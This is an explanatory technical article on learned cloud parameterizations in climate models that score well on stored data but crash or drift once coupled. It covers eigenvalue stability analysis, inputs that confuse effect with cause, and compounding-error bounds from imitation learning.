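# Learned components that pass offline tests but destabilize closed-loop systems

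## How a learned component works inside a climate model

A learned component is a neural network, or another statistical model fitted to data, that does one job inside a larger system. In a closed-loop system, the component's outputs help determine its next inputs. For example, when a steering network turns a car, it changes what the car's camera films next. Developers usually test the component first on stored data, where its outputs don't affect later inputs. Some components pass this test but destabilize the system they join, a problem best documented in climate modelling. Some neural networks used to represent clouds scored well on stored data but then made the simulated atmosphere drift away from a realistic state, or stopped the simulation altogether.

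*Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics* (Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues, 2020) offers an early and unusually clean comparison of two learned components trained on the same data. Each was designed to supply the heating and moistening that clouds and rain cause in a global atmospheric model with a grid of about 200 km. One was a neural network, and the other was a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. The training set held about 1.8 million atmospheric columns from August 2016, and the test set held about a million from the first week of September. On the test set, the network was more accurate than the forest at every height in the atmosphere. But in ten-day simulations with the climate model, the run with the network crashed after about seven days, while the run with the forest finished. Over longer times, global averages drifted in the simulations with learned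 components.

The simulations began on 5 August, the first day covered by the training data, so an unfamiliar season cannot explain the crash. By day seven, the network's own earlier outputs had helped produce the atmospheric state it received as input.

### Grid cells, solver and time step

A climate model divides the atmosphere into grid cells, commonly 50 to 100 km across, in a few dozen layers. The cells stacked above one patch of the surface form a column. A fluid-dynamics solver, called the dynamical core, uses known physical laws to compute how air, heat and moisture move between cells. The solver cannot represent anything smaller than a cell. Clouds can be as small as a few hundred metres (Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine, 2018, *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models*), but they carry heat and moisture upward, reflect sunlight and produce rain.

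A parameterization fills this gap. It takes the state of a column, such as the temperature and humidity at each level, and estimates what the unresolved clouds do to that column as a whole. Its outputs are tendencies, or rates of change: so many kelvin of warming per second at this level, so many grams of water vapour lost at that one. The model multiplies each tendency by the length of the time step and adds the result to the state. In simplified form, one step is

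x(t+1) = x(t) + Δt·[D(x(t)) + f(x(t))]

Here x(t) is the state of the whole atmosphere at step t, and Δt is the step length, often 30 minutes. D is the resolved dynamics plus any hand-built schemes the modellers keep, and f is the learned part. The larger simulation around f is called the host model. Real hosts apply the terms one after another, and their solvers often take shorter steps than their cloud schemes, but the formula keeps the important structure.

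D updates each column using data from that column and its neighbours, because wind blows between them. Most designs give f data from only the column being updated, because the atmosphere mixes quickly in the vertical. The 200 km model of Brenowitz and colleagues applies the same f to each of its 13,824 columns at every step. D then carries the effects of f in one column to the others.

At the second step, the input to f is x(t+1), which already contains Δt·f(x(t)). Any error in the first output is therefore part of the second input, after D has moved it around and perhaps made it larger. A host with a 30-minute step repeats this loop 17,520 times in a simulated year.

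### Why modellers want to learn f

The direct way to get clouds right is to shrink the grid cells until the solver can represent them. In *Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution*, Klocke, Frauen and colleagues (2025) simulated atmosphere, ocean and land on a 1.25 km grid, using 20,480 graphics processors, about 85% of the JUPITER supercomputer. The simulation covered 145.7 days of climate per day of computing. At that speed, a single century would occupy most of the machine for about 250 days. Klocke and colleagues say century-long studies become practical at roughly 3,000 simulated days per day. A 1.25 km grid is still too coarse for the smallest clouds, and halving the spacing would make the simulation eight times slower on the same machine, because it would need four times as many columns and twice as many time steps.

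Coarser models rely on hand-built parameterizations, usually an idealized picture of a cloud, such as a plume of rising air that mixes with its surroundings, plus some constants that modellers tune. Such a scheme can be wrong because its constants are off or because its equation has the wrong form (Bracco, Brajart and colleagues, 2024, *Machine Learning for the Physics of Climate*), and tuning can only help with the constants. Some of the resulting errors have lasted for decades. The conventional model that Rasp and colleagues ran for comparison put two bands of tropical rain where there should be one and produced too much drizzle and too few downpours. *Improved Precipitation Variability in the Community Atmosphere Model* (Levine, Mooers and colleagues, 2026) calls the conventional schemes for deep convection, the rising of warm moist air that builds storm clouds, a primary source of uncertainty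 in global climate models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (Beucler, Neelin and colleagues, 2026) says much the same about turbulence, clouds and convection together.

Learning f saves computation in long runs. Researchers run a fine simulation once, over a short period, fit a statistical model to what the clouds did in it, and then use that model in long runs on a coarse grid. The network of Rasp and colleagues did its part of the work about 20 times faster than the cloud simulation it had learned from. Finer training data would not slow it down, because a network's running time depends on its size and not on how much computation its training data took to produce.

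The result is a hybrid model that keeps the physical solver and learns only f from data. Some groups instead train a network to predict the whole next state of the atmosphere, which removes D from the formula too. These emulators also take their own outputs as inputs, and Beucler and colleagues note that many AI weather models drift or become unstable after several months.

### Where the training data come from

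To train f, researchers need many examples of a column's state paired with the tendencies its clouds produced. These examples come from two main sources.

Superparameterization places a small cloud-resolving model inside every column of a coarse host model. In the version that Rasp and colleagues used, the small model is a strip of eight columns, each 4 km wide, and it takes ninety 20-second steps for every 30-minute step of the host. It receives the state of the host's column and returns heating and moistening rates, which together form the input-output pairs that f needs. One simulated year gave about 140 million pairs. The host and the small model are clearly separated, so the changes due to clouds don't have to be worked out afterwards. Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection* that the method also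 introduces distortions, because the strips are narrow and two-dimensional and the split into large and small scales is artificial.

The other source is coarse-graining. Researchers run a fine model over the whole globe and average its output over the larger cells of the intended host. The difficulty is that the averaged output does not contain f as a ready-made quantity. Bracco and colleagues give the general form. Suppose the fine model obeys dx/dt = F(x). Averaging over a coarse cell gives

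d mean(x)/dt = F(mean(x)) + [mean(F(x)) − F(mean(x))]

A coarse solver can compute the first term, but f has to supply the bracket. The bracket is not zero because F is nonlinear, so the average of F differs from F of the average. For example, unresolved motion transports heat upward by mean(w·H) − mean(w)·mean(H), where w is the vertical wind and H is the heat content of the air relative to some baseline. If half of a cell rises with w = 1 and H = 1 while the other half sinks with w = −1 and H = −1, both averages are zero. A coarse solver then computes no transport, even though the true average of w·H is 1.

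Researchers must estimate the bracket, so the "truth" in an offline test on coarse-grained data depends partly on how they do it. Brenowitz and colleagues took the total rate of change from a 3 km simulation and subtracted the part that the coarse model's known physics would produce. To estimate that part, they ran the coarse model without its cloud schemes and continually pulled it toward the fine data, with a time scale of three hours, because starting it directly from the averaged fields causes violent adjustments that spoil the estimate. A longer time scale would have given smoother but more biased estimates.

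High-resolution global simulations are also short. Levine and colleagues trained their network on 34 days of one northern winter. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (Sarauer, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a cloud scheme that was developed from 12 days of usable data and then ran for ten simulated years.

### Offline tests and coupled runs

Work on a learned parameterization usually follows the order that Stephan Rasp describes in *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases* (2019). Researchers take data from a reference simulation, fit a model to part of it, and check the model against the rest. They then build the model into the host climate model's code and run the two together. The check is the offline test. All its inputs come from stored data, so a bad output lowers the score but has no further effect. In the coupled run,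 which climate papers call running the component "online", the component's outputs affect its later inputs.

Offline tests mostly use two scores. R² is the share of the variance in the target that the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean. Root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error. It has the same units as the predicted quantity and gives large errors extra weight. A component's scores can vary widely between its outputs. In Yuval and O'Gorman's *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling* (2020), a random forest trained for a 48 km grid reached an R² of 0.73 for the tendency of falling rain and snow but only 0.31 for the energy tendency.

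A component with a high R² can also be biased. In the 2020 comparison of forest and network, the network had the higher R² at all levels, but its heating rates, averaged over the globe and the test week, were further from the truth than the forest's. Its errors on individual columns were smaller but cancelled less in the average. This bias looks minor in an offline test, but in a coupled run the host adds it to the state at every step.

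Coupled results also depend partly on chance. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, so changing only the seed produces a different network. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Noise*, judged coupled results to be so noisy that they trained 330 networks for each of nine designs, randomly varying settings such as depth and learning rate. Brenowitz and colleagues compared one network with one forest, from one starting date. Their comparison shows that the offline ranking can reverse in a coupled run, but not how often this happens.

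Coupled runs can crash or drift. A run crashes when it stops because its values have become numerically or physically impossible. A run drifts when it departs slowly and systematically from the reference, and it may continue for years. In the 2020 comparison, the forest's simulation did well on total water vapour for a few days and then began to dry out. The network's simulation showed fewer signs of trouble before it crashed. It had the best forecasts of the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather, and its global average height stayed closer to the reference than the forest's until the crash. The conventional model, with hand-built cloud schemes, drifted less than either, though both learned components gave better forecasts for up to five days.

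A run can also avoid crashing and still reproduce the climate poorly. Fidelity is how closely a surviving run matches its reference. The network of Levine and colleagues ran stably in a full climate model for 15 simulated years. It moved the daily peak of tropical rain over land to the late afternoon, whereas the standard scheme wrongly puts it at midday in many regions. But its map of average rainfall was worse than the standard model's, with a root-mean-square error of 1.27 mm per day against 1.00. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the network, since modellers had tuned the rest of the climate model to work with the standard scheme and did not retune it for the network.

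Stability and accuracy need separate scores. Lin and colleagues count a run as stable if it completes one simulated year, and they compute coupled error only for stable runs. A design could therefore have a low error even if most of its networks crashed.

### Why a random forest's outputs stay bounded

A decision tree sorts its input by a series of yes-or-no tests, for example whether the humidity at a certain level exceeds a threshold. Each path through the tests ends in a leaf. During training, every example lands in some leaf, and the leaf stores the average of the outputs of the examples that landed there. O'Gorman and Dwyer (2018), in *Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection*, built a forest of ten such trees, with at least ten examples in each leaf, and averaged the trees' answers. The forest's output for any input x is then a weighted average of training outputs:

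f(x) = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ, with every weight at least 0 and all the weights adding up to 1

A random forest predicts an average of training outputs, so its prediction cannot fall outside their range. If it receives a column far hotter than any in the training data, its tests send that column to a leaf that holds real training columns, and the forest returns their average heating. A neural network has no such limit. Its layers multiply inputs by fitted weights and add the results. With the most common activation function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, the whole network is a function made of linear pieces. The outermost piece continues beyond the training data, so the output can grow in proportion to the distance from that data. Brenowitz and colleagues, in their work on interpreting these networks, found that the predicted heating and moistening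 can grow without bound once the inputs leave the training range, which they call catastrophic.

A random forest predicts by averaging training examples, so if every example conserves energy and has no negative rainfall, its predictions will too, as O'Gorman and Dwyer show. Their forest had an offline R² of 0.82 and ran stably in its host climate model.

But a bounded output can still be wrong. When O'Gorman and Dwyer trained a forest on a climate with a mean surface temperature of 288 K and tested it on one at 295 K, it had no skill at predicting convective heating within about 25 degrees of the equator. Bounding the tendency also doesn't bound the state. A small constant drying rate, applied at every step, will eventually remove all the water from a column, and the slow drying in the 2020 comparison shows that a forest can err in one direction for days.

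Forests also need a lot of memory, because they store their trees and all the leaf averages. Yuval, O'Gorman and Hill (2020), in *Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization*, found that a network needed about 1,900 times less memory than a forest for the same task. Their study is also the best evidence that networks need not crash. They too trained both kinds of model on the same data, from a 12 km simulation of an idealized planet covered by ocean, and the network was again more accurate offline. This time both ran stably on a 96 km grid and produced climates of similar quality. Even a cruder network with a single hidden layer ran for the full 600 days, although it got the distribution of rainfall wrong.

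Yuval and colleagues credit their handling of the data. They computed each physical process separately from the state at a single instant, whereas some earlier work combined processes or estimated tendencies from differences over three hours. They also excluded the stratosphere from the network's inputs, and including it made the simulation unstable. Their simulated planet had no continents or mountains, unlike the one in the comparison by Brenowitz and colleagues, so the two results do not conflict outright. Stability can also differ between networks with the same architecture. Brenowitz and colleagues examined two such networks, both trained on superparameterized simulations. One was carefully tuned and trained on strips of eight cloud columns, and it ran for years. The other was tuned less and trained on strips of 32, and every coupled run with it crashed within 2 to 15 days.

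## Why small errors can make a stable loop unstable

A network's average error on stored data is a poor predictor of whether a coupled run will be stable. Stability depends on how much the network's output changes when its input changes slightly, and on how the host model responds to that change. A network with almost no average error can still respond wrongly to one small disturbance, which the loop then amplifies.

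### A two-mode example

Suppose the atmosphere has only two modes, meaning two patterns of departure from normal, with sizes x₁ and x₂. At every step the resolved dynamics multiply each mode by 1.10, and the true cloud process subtracts 0.15 of it:

x(t+1) = 1.10·x(t) − 0.15·x(t) = 0.95·x(t)

Both modes would shrink by 5% per step if undisturbed, but small random disturbances from the weather keep them from dying out. In the training data, the standard deviation is 1 for mode 1 and 0.01 for mode 2.

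Now replace the cloud process with a network that is exact on mode 1 and always returns zero for mode 2. The outputs it should produce have a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225 for mode 1 and 0.0015² = 0.00000225 for mode 2. The network misses only the second amount, so its R² over both outputs together is

1 − 0.00000225/0.02250225 ≈ 0.9999

In a coupled run, mode 2 now grows by 10% at every step, with nothing to counteract it. Starting from 0.01, it reaches 1 in about 48 steps, or one day if a step lasts 30 minutes.

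A second network has the correct slope, −0.15, on both modes, but adds independent random noise to its output for mode 1. The noise has a variance of 0.01125 at each step, which lowers R² to 0.5. This network is far worse offline, but the coupled run stays bounded because each error shrinks by 5% a step after it enters the state. The accumulated error variance settles at 0.01125/(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.115, a standard deviation of about 0.34. Because the noise is independent of the natural variation, the variances add, and the total standard deviation of mode 1 rises only from 1 to about 1.06.

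If the network's output is always too high by b, the mode settles 20b above its proper value, since 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. This constant error gives the run the wrong average climate but doesn't make it blow up.

Scoring mode 2 separately would have revealed the first network's failure, because its R² there is zero. This is harder in a real atmosphere because the patterns that grow combine temperature, humidity and wind over many levels. They also depend on the host model, so developers don't know in advance which ones to score.

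Something close to the two-mode case happened in a full climate model. Hu, Subramaniam and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Machine-Learning Parameterization of Subgrid Processes with Real Geography and Full-physics Emulation*, compared two network designs trained on the same superparameterized data. Only one design had built-in rules about where liquid and ice cloud can exist. Their R² values were similar overall, and every run with either design completed a simulated year. But the global temperature error often exceeded 5 K without the rules, compared with about 2 K with them.

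The main offline difference was at several high levels where the air is too cold for liquid cloud. When the wind carries liquid cloud there, the cloud-resolving model removes it. The network without the rules had little skill at predicting this removal, and in the coupled run liquid cloud built up in the upper tropical atmosphere. Hu and colleagues hypothesize that the errors grew because cloud formation was poorly constrained. The buildup supports this, since liquid cloud would accumulate if the network didn't remove it.

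### The slope of the whole step

The same reasoning applies to the full host model, where each step adds Δt·[D(x) + f(x)], the combined effect of the resolved dynamics and the learned component. Take two runs whose states differ by a small amount δ. To a good approximation, the difference one step later is

δ(t+1) = [I + Δt·(D′ + f′)]·δ(t)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves δ unchanged, and D′ and f′ are matrices of slopes, where each entry is the change in one output per unit change in one input. The whole bracket is the Jacobian of the step. Its eigenvectors are patterns that keep their form from one step to the next, and the step multiplies each one by a factor, its eigenvalue. A pattern grows if its eigenvalue is larger than 1 in absolute value. In the two-mode example, both true eigenvalues are 0.95, but the network with an R² of 0.9999 changes one of them to 1.10.

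An offline test compares the values of f with the truth but does not check the slope, f′, and a small error in value can come with a large error in slope. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by as much as 1. Mean squared error, the usual training objective, also measures only errors in value. Because D′ appears in the same bracket as f′, nobody can determine stability from the network alone.

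*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) applies this analysis to networks that predict the whole next state. In these networks, the entire Jacobian comes from the learned update. The eigenvalues of that Jacobian give a linear theory of how quickly errors accumulate as the emulator runs.

Small differences grow in the real atmosphere too, so growth alone is not a fault. Hu and colleagues ran their reference model, which contained no neural network, three more times from the same starting state. The runs differed only by tiny rounding errors, which grew until even the monthly averages differed, but the weather in every run was still realistic. The loop becomes unstable when the component adds growing patterns that real air doesn't have and nothing else in the loop limits them.

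Stored data can leave many such patterns nearly untested. *A toy model to investigate stability of AI-based dynamical systems* extends the Lorenz system, a set of three equations for chaotic convection, to more dimensions. Networks trained on a single trajectory of the original system reproduced it easily. In the extended system, they produced unstable trajectories more often as the number of dimensions rose. This is probably because one trajectory varies little in some directions, so the training data barely constrain the network's slopes there, as with mode 2.

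### Stable in one column, unstable in three dimensions

The clearest evidence that stability is a property of the coupled system comes from a neural network that worked when coupled to one model and failed when coupled to another. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2018), in *Prognostic Validation of a Neural Network Unified Physics Parameterization*, began with a single-column model, which represents one column of air and uses recorded values for the effect of the surrounding winds. The network can therefore change the column's temperature and humidity but not the winds.

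Even this partial loop could fail. In slides on the work, titled *Machine Learning for Moist Physics Parameterization*, Bretherton (2018) reports that a network trained to minimize its error one three-hour step ahead typically blew up within a day. When the training penalized errors over 20 steps instead, the column stayed stable and accurate for 80 days. Five hidden units (internal nodes) were enough to minimize the one-step error and explain 60 to 70% of the variance in heating and moistening, but minimizing the long-term error as well took 128 units.

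In the next test, Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019) put a neural network into a three-dimensional atmospheric simulation, described in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*. They trained it on about 5.2 million columns from 80 days of a 4 km simulation of an ocean-covered planet, averaged onto a 160 km grid. The network had three hidden layers of 256 units, and its training objective penalized single-column runs that strayed too far over two and a half days. Single-column runs were stable, but the three-dimensional simulation crashed. *Peering into the black box of machine learning parameterization*, a conference abstract on this setup, reports that the crashes came five to nine days into the forecast.

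A two-variable loop shows how this can happen. Let q be the excess humidity high in a column and w the excess upward motion. With invented numbers, and time in days, suppose

dq/dt = −q + w

dw/dt = q − 0.2·w

In the first equation, excess humidity decays but rising air replenishes it. In the second, humidity causes heating, which makes the air rise, while friction slows the motion. In a single-column model, w comes from a recording, so only the first equation is active, and any error in q fades at a rate of 1 per day. With both equations active, the growth rate λ satisfies (λ + 1)(λ + 0.2) = 1, which has a solution of about 0.48 per day. The disturbance then doubles roughly every day and a half, although each variable would decay on its own.

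A penalty based on single-column runs can't detect this second path, because those runs use recorded winds, which don't respond to the network. Brenowitz and Bretherton examined the network's slopes to find out whether their model had such a path.

### Using an effect as a cause

Brenowitz and Bretherton computed the network's linearized response function, the table of slopes called f′ above, for the average column at the equator. Each entry gives the change in heating or moistening at one level when temperature or humidity changes slightly at another. Software for training networks can calculate these slopes exactly through automatic differentiation.

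The network was extremely sensitive to humidity near 200 millibars, around the top of the troposphere. Adding 1 gram of water per kilogram of air there made it predict more than 10 grams per kilogram per day of extra drying at every lower level. This makes little physical sense, since deep convection starts near the surface and builds upward. In response functions that the atmospheric scientist Zhiming Kuang had derived from a cloud-resolving model, heating at a given level depended mainly on conditions below it. The network was also least accurate at the levels to which it was most sensitive.

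The sensitivity reflected a real correlation. Storms carry water to the upper troposphere, where it lasts only about three hours. The stored snapshots were also three hours apart, so high humidity at that level almost always meant that a storm was in progress below. A network trained to predict rain and heating can lower its error by using this humidity as a sign of a storm. This does no harm offline, because the storm is almost always present in the stored data.

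In a coupled run, the same association can create a storm. If a little extra moisture appears aloft, the network predicts rain and heating in the column below. Tropical air rises when heated and carries more moisture aloft, so the network predicts still more heating. Brenowitz and Bretherton found very wet, intense storms, each about the size of a grid cell, near the equator in the run that later crashed. They compare the storms with a known problem in hand-built schemes that tie rainfall to how much moisture the winds gather into a column. Critics of those schemes had argued that rain drives the winds to gather moisture, not the reverse.

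Brenowitz and Bretherton then retrained the network without humidity inputs from above roughly the 450-millibar level or temperature inputs from above roughly the 225-millibar level. The new network ran for up to 100 days without crashing. Its R² was only about 0.6 for heating and moistening in the lower troposphere, but its moistening responded about ten times more weakly to the inputs. Its forecasts of temperature and humidity had about half the error of a run with no treatment of unresolved clouds, which crashed after nine days.

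Removing the inputs stopped the runaway growth, but the coupled climate still drifted. The Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, weakened by about half within ten days, and net tropical rainfall fell 40% below the reference.

Heuer, Schwabe and colleagues later found a similar pattern in a different model. In *Interpretable multiscale Machine Learning-Based Parameterizations of Convection for ICON* (2023), they trained several kinds of machine-learning model on 2.5 km simulations of the tropical Atlantic. A U-Net, a network that processes the column at several vertical scales, performed best offline. When they measured how much each input contributed to its predictions, the amount of rain already in the air accounted for more than half, so the network was inferring convection from the rain that convection had produced.

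Removing rain and snow from the network's inputs lowered R² by only about 0.03. When coupled to the ICON climate model on an 80 km grid, the reduced network was considerably more stable than the full one and completed the planned 180 days. Heuer and colleagues expected the full network's reversed causation to do no harm on another stored dataset, where rain and convection would still occur together, so they did not test it on one.

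These experiments support the causal explanation but don't rule out another. Removing an influential input also weakens the network's overall response, which can stabilize a loop whether or not the input was a cause. A network can also be stable with many inputs. Hu and colleagues gave their U-Nets extra information about the winds and about convection at earlier steps, and all of these networks completed a year, while simpler networks without those inputs crashed within three months. The two groups also differed in architecture, so the comparison can't show which change helped.

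### Coupling the response to gravity waves

The response function shows what the network does to a column, but growth also depends on how the winds react. *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, by Brenowitz and colleagues, adds that reaction in a form simple enough to solve without running a climate model. It uses gravity waves, in which air pushed upward becomes heavier than its surroundings, sinks back, overshoots and disturbs the air around it. These are the fastest waves in large-scale atmospheric dynamics, so a quick instability could plausibly begin with them.

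The calculation starts from a base state, such as the average tropical column, and follows small departures in humidity q, heat content s and upward motion w at every level. For a wave of wavenumber k, which is 2π divided by the wavelength, the equations are

dq/dt = −w·q̄′ + Q₂

ds/dt = −w·s̄′ + Q₁

dw/dt = k²·G(s) − w/(5 days)

The terms q̄′ and s̄′ are the rates at which humidity and heat content change with height in the base state. In the first two equations, rising air carries up the humidity and heat content of the air below it. In the third, G converts a profile of warmth into one of upward acceleration, because warm air is buoyant. The last term is friction. The network enters the equations through the moistening Q₂ and the heating Q₁, which the response function gives as weighted sums of q and s over all levels.

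Every term is now linear, so the three equations combine into one matrix acting on the list of all q, s and w values. The researchers compute its eigenvalues for a range of wavelengths. The real part of an eigenvalue is the growth rate, and the wave grows if it is positive. The negative of the imaginary part, divided by k, is the phase speed, at which the wave's crests travel. The eigenvector is the wave's vertical structure.

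For the network that had crashed the three-dimensional simulation, the calculation produced many growing waves with speeds between 10 and 25 m/s. One wave with a wavelength of 6,283 km travelled at 44 m/s and grew at a rate of 1.29 per day, making it about 3.6 times larger each day. Its vertical structure resembled no known form of organized convection.

The 2019 experiment had removed humidity and temperature together. To separate their effects, Brenowitz and colleagues set the corresponding entries of the response function to zero and repeated the calculation. They counted a wave as growing if its growth rate exceeded 0.05 per day.

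| Humidity aloft | Temperature aloft | Fastest growing wave | Coupled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | 50 m/s | Crashed |
| Kept | Removed | 50 m/s | Not reported |
| Removed | Kept | 100 m/s | Not reported |
| Removed | Removed | 1 m/s | No crash |

By this calculation, removing humidity alone would not have been enough, even though humidity was the first input suspected. But only the first and last rows have a coupled simulation to check them against.

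Stationary growing modes remained in all four cases. One had a wavelength of 628 km and took about three days to grow by a factor of 2.7. It consisted mostly of moisture and upward motion, and similar modes help storms cluster in detailed cloud simulations. Brenowitz and colleagues conclude that crashes occur with growing waves that travel faster than 5 m/s, while stationary ones do not cause catastrophic instability. The 5 m/s threshold is empirical. It separates the networks in their study but does not follow from the wave equations.

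### Networks that input removal did not stabilize

The same paper tests the method on the two superparameterized networks mentioned earlier, one of which ran for years while the other always crashed within 2 to 15 days.

Reversed causation does not seem to be the general explanation for such crashes, because removing the upper-level inputs did not help in this case. When Brenowitz and colleagues removed temperature and humidity from the top 15 of the 30 levels, the unstable network still crashed after about three days. Its failures also developed more gradually than the earlier ones, and mostly outside the tropics.

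The training data may explain part of the difference. Superparameterized data separate the state before convection from the effect of convection on it, whereas snapshots taken every three hours mix the two. Brenowitz and Bretherton suggested that more frequent output might have made their problem less severe.

Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that the instability in the superparameterized networks came from an imperfect fit, made worse by limited tuning. The unstable network produced too much heating and moistening in moist columns prone to deep convection, and this excess could feed a growing patch of moisture. It also damped disturbances more weakly than the stable network.

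Earlier work with this family suggests that the network's design also matters. Rasp and colleagues encountered unstable modes with one or two hidden layers and needed at least four for good results. Beyond four, better training scores were only weakly related to better coupled behaviour, so they chose nine layers to stay well within the stable range. Pritchard, a co-author of the study, later wrote in a slide summarizing the superparameterized work that "instabilities abound and stable runs are rare." With the coarse-grained data, however, Brenowitz and Bretherton found that adding layers or parameters did not prevent a crash.

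The slopes of these networks were so noisy that, in the wave calculation, even the network known to run for years appeared to support growing waves faster than 300 m/s. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore averaged the response function over many slightly altered copies of the input. They multiplied each input value by 1 + z, where z is a random number with a mean of zero and a chosen spread.

With a spread of 1%, the stable network had only a few slowly growing modes around the state from which one of the crashes developed. The unstable network had many modes that grew at about 1 per day and travelled at 5 to 20 m/s. Averaging over a wider spread reduced the growth, and at 25% the fastest growth rate for travelling waves was about 0.001 per day.

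If averaging removed the growing waves from the calculation, a climate model that used similarly averaged outputs should last longer. To test this, the researchers ran the host model using, in each column, the mean of 128 predictions, each made from a randomly altered input. They tried five spreads for the alterations, between 1% and 25%, with four starting dates for each. No run lasted more than 21 days at 15% or less, but much longer runs became possible at 20%. In the wave calculation, the number of unstable modes had fallen most sharply near 16%.

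That agreement is the best evidence for the method, because the earlier comparisons explained crashes that had already happened. The averaging still isn't a good repair, because random changes of 20% can push inputs outside the training data, where large biases are likely. Brenowitz and colleagues advise against averaging as a general way to stabilize such networks.

### Limits of the wave calculation

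The equations describe waves in a vertical slice of atmosphere and assume no average wind and no planetary rotation. Rotation matters greatly outside the tropics, where the unstable superparameterized network failed. The researchers did not expect such a simple model to predict those failures accurately, so its success with the averaging experiment is encouraging but somewhat surprising.

The result also depends on which base state the analyst chooses, because slopes differ between states. Choosing the state just before a crash requires already knowing when the crash happens. For the noisy networks, the analyst must also choose how much to smooth the slopes. Without smoothing, the method would have rejected a network that works. The evidence covers one network from the coarse-grained family, with and without its upper-level inputs, and two from the superparameterized family. These are too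 few networks to estimate how often the method would miss an unstable network or reject a stable one.

The method needs meaningful slopes, which rules out random forests, because a forest's output changes only in jumps.

Even a correct eigenvalue describes only the start of a failure. It gives a constant daily growth factor, which applies only while the disturbance is too small to change the slopes. Once the disturbance is larger, growth may level off, as it does in ordinary weather. Brenowitz and colleagues suspect that in the crashing runs, the early growth pushed the simulated atmosphere to the edge of the training data, and the final blow-up came when the network extrapolated beyond it.

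## How a component changes the states it meets

An offline score measures a component's accuracy only on states like those in the stored data. A coupled run can reach states that are rare or absent in those data, where the component may be much less accurate.

### Two averages over different states

Let ℓ(x) be the component's error in state x. The offline test and the coupled run average this error over different states:

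offline error = average of ℓ(x) over states drawn from d_data

coupled error = average of ℓ(x) over states drawn from d_f

The distribution of states in the reference system, which supplied the training data, is d_data, and d_f is the distribution that arises when the component f runs in the loop. Self-induced shift is the part of the difference between d_data and d_f that f's earlier outputs cause. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) point out that training is difficult because any change to f also changes d_f. In a complex system, researchers can't calculate d_f and can only sample it by running the component.

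In the earlier two-mode example, the network that always returned zero for mode 2 has a typical error of 0.0015 on that mode in the stored data. After 48 coupled steps, the error is about 0.15, a hundred times larger, although the network hasn't changed.

Two other problems can make a component do worse in use than in training. Overfitting occurs when a network learns chance features of its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same kind. External shift occurs when something outside the loop changes the inputs. O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest lost its skill in the tropics of a warmer climate because of external shift. Self-induced shift can't explain that failure, because the test was offline.

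| Problem | Source of the test states | Comparison that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | New data from the old system | Error is higher than on the training data |
| External shift | Data from a changed system, with the reference component still in place | Error is higher than on new data from the old system |
| Self-induced shift | Data logged from the component's own coupled run, under the old conditions | Error is higher than on new data from the old system |

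An ordinary held-out set covers only the first row. The test in the last row is harder to run because it requires correct answers for states the reference system may never have visited. With superparameterization, researchers could run the small cloud model on the logged columns. With coarse-grained data, they would need new fine-resolution simulations started from those states.

### One mistake in a thousand

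Much of the theory of self-induced shift comes from imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. For example, a network might learn to steer from recordings of a human driver. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary training data. For a learned parameterization, the reference cloud simulation corresponds to the expert.

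Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that even a small error rate ε can raise a learner's total cost over T steps by as much as εT² above the expert's. Here ε is the fraction of the states the expert visits in which the learner's action differs from the expert's, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1.

An offline error rate of ε = 0.001 over T = 1,000 steps suggests one mistake per run, since εT = 1. But εT² is 1,000, which is the total loss if every step incurs the maximum.

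The proof, as restated in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (2019), splits the cost of each step into two parts:

cost at step t ≤ p·(average cost if no mistake has happened yet) + (1 − p)·1

Here p is the probability that the learner has made no mistake before step t. Until its first mistake, the learner visits only states that the expert visits, where ε limits its errors. After a mistake, it may be in a state with no training data, where ε gives no such limit, so the proof assumes the full cost of 1 for every remaining step. The probability of a mistake by any given step is at most εT, and summing this over T steps gives a bound of εT².

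A run reaches this worst case only if the mistake comes at the start. A learner that always errs on the first step and never on the expert's other states has an average error rate of 0.001, but it can be lost for all 1,000 steps. If the chance of a mistake is 0.001 at every step and the learner never recovers, it is lost for about 368 steps on average. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. If the program's error rate is 0.001 when the previous item is correct, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 mistakes in 1,000 steps when the program uses its own predictions as input.

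In *Global overview of Imitation Learning*, Attia and Dayan (2018) write that the main weakness of cloning is that the learner can't recover from a mistake. Ross and colleagues prove a milder bound for tasks where recovery is possible. If one mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert acts from then on, the learner's extra cost is at most uεT. In the example above, u = 5 gives a bound of 5 instead of 1,000. However, ε here is the error rate in the states the learner itself reaches, which an offline test doesn't measure. Dataset aggregation is designed to reduce this error rate by training the learner on the expert's answers in those states.

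### When longer runs need not be worse

The εT² bound takes the error rate as given. Foster and colleagues (2024) asked how large the error would be after training on n complete demonstrations. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (Cao and Xie, 2026) summarizes their result as an extra cost of order T·log(N)/n when the expert is deterministic and is one of N candidate policies (rules for choosing actions). As a share of the maximum possible cost, T, this extra cost doesn't grow with the length of the run.

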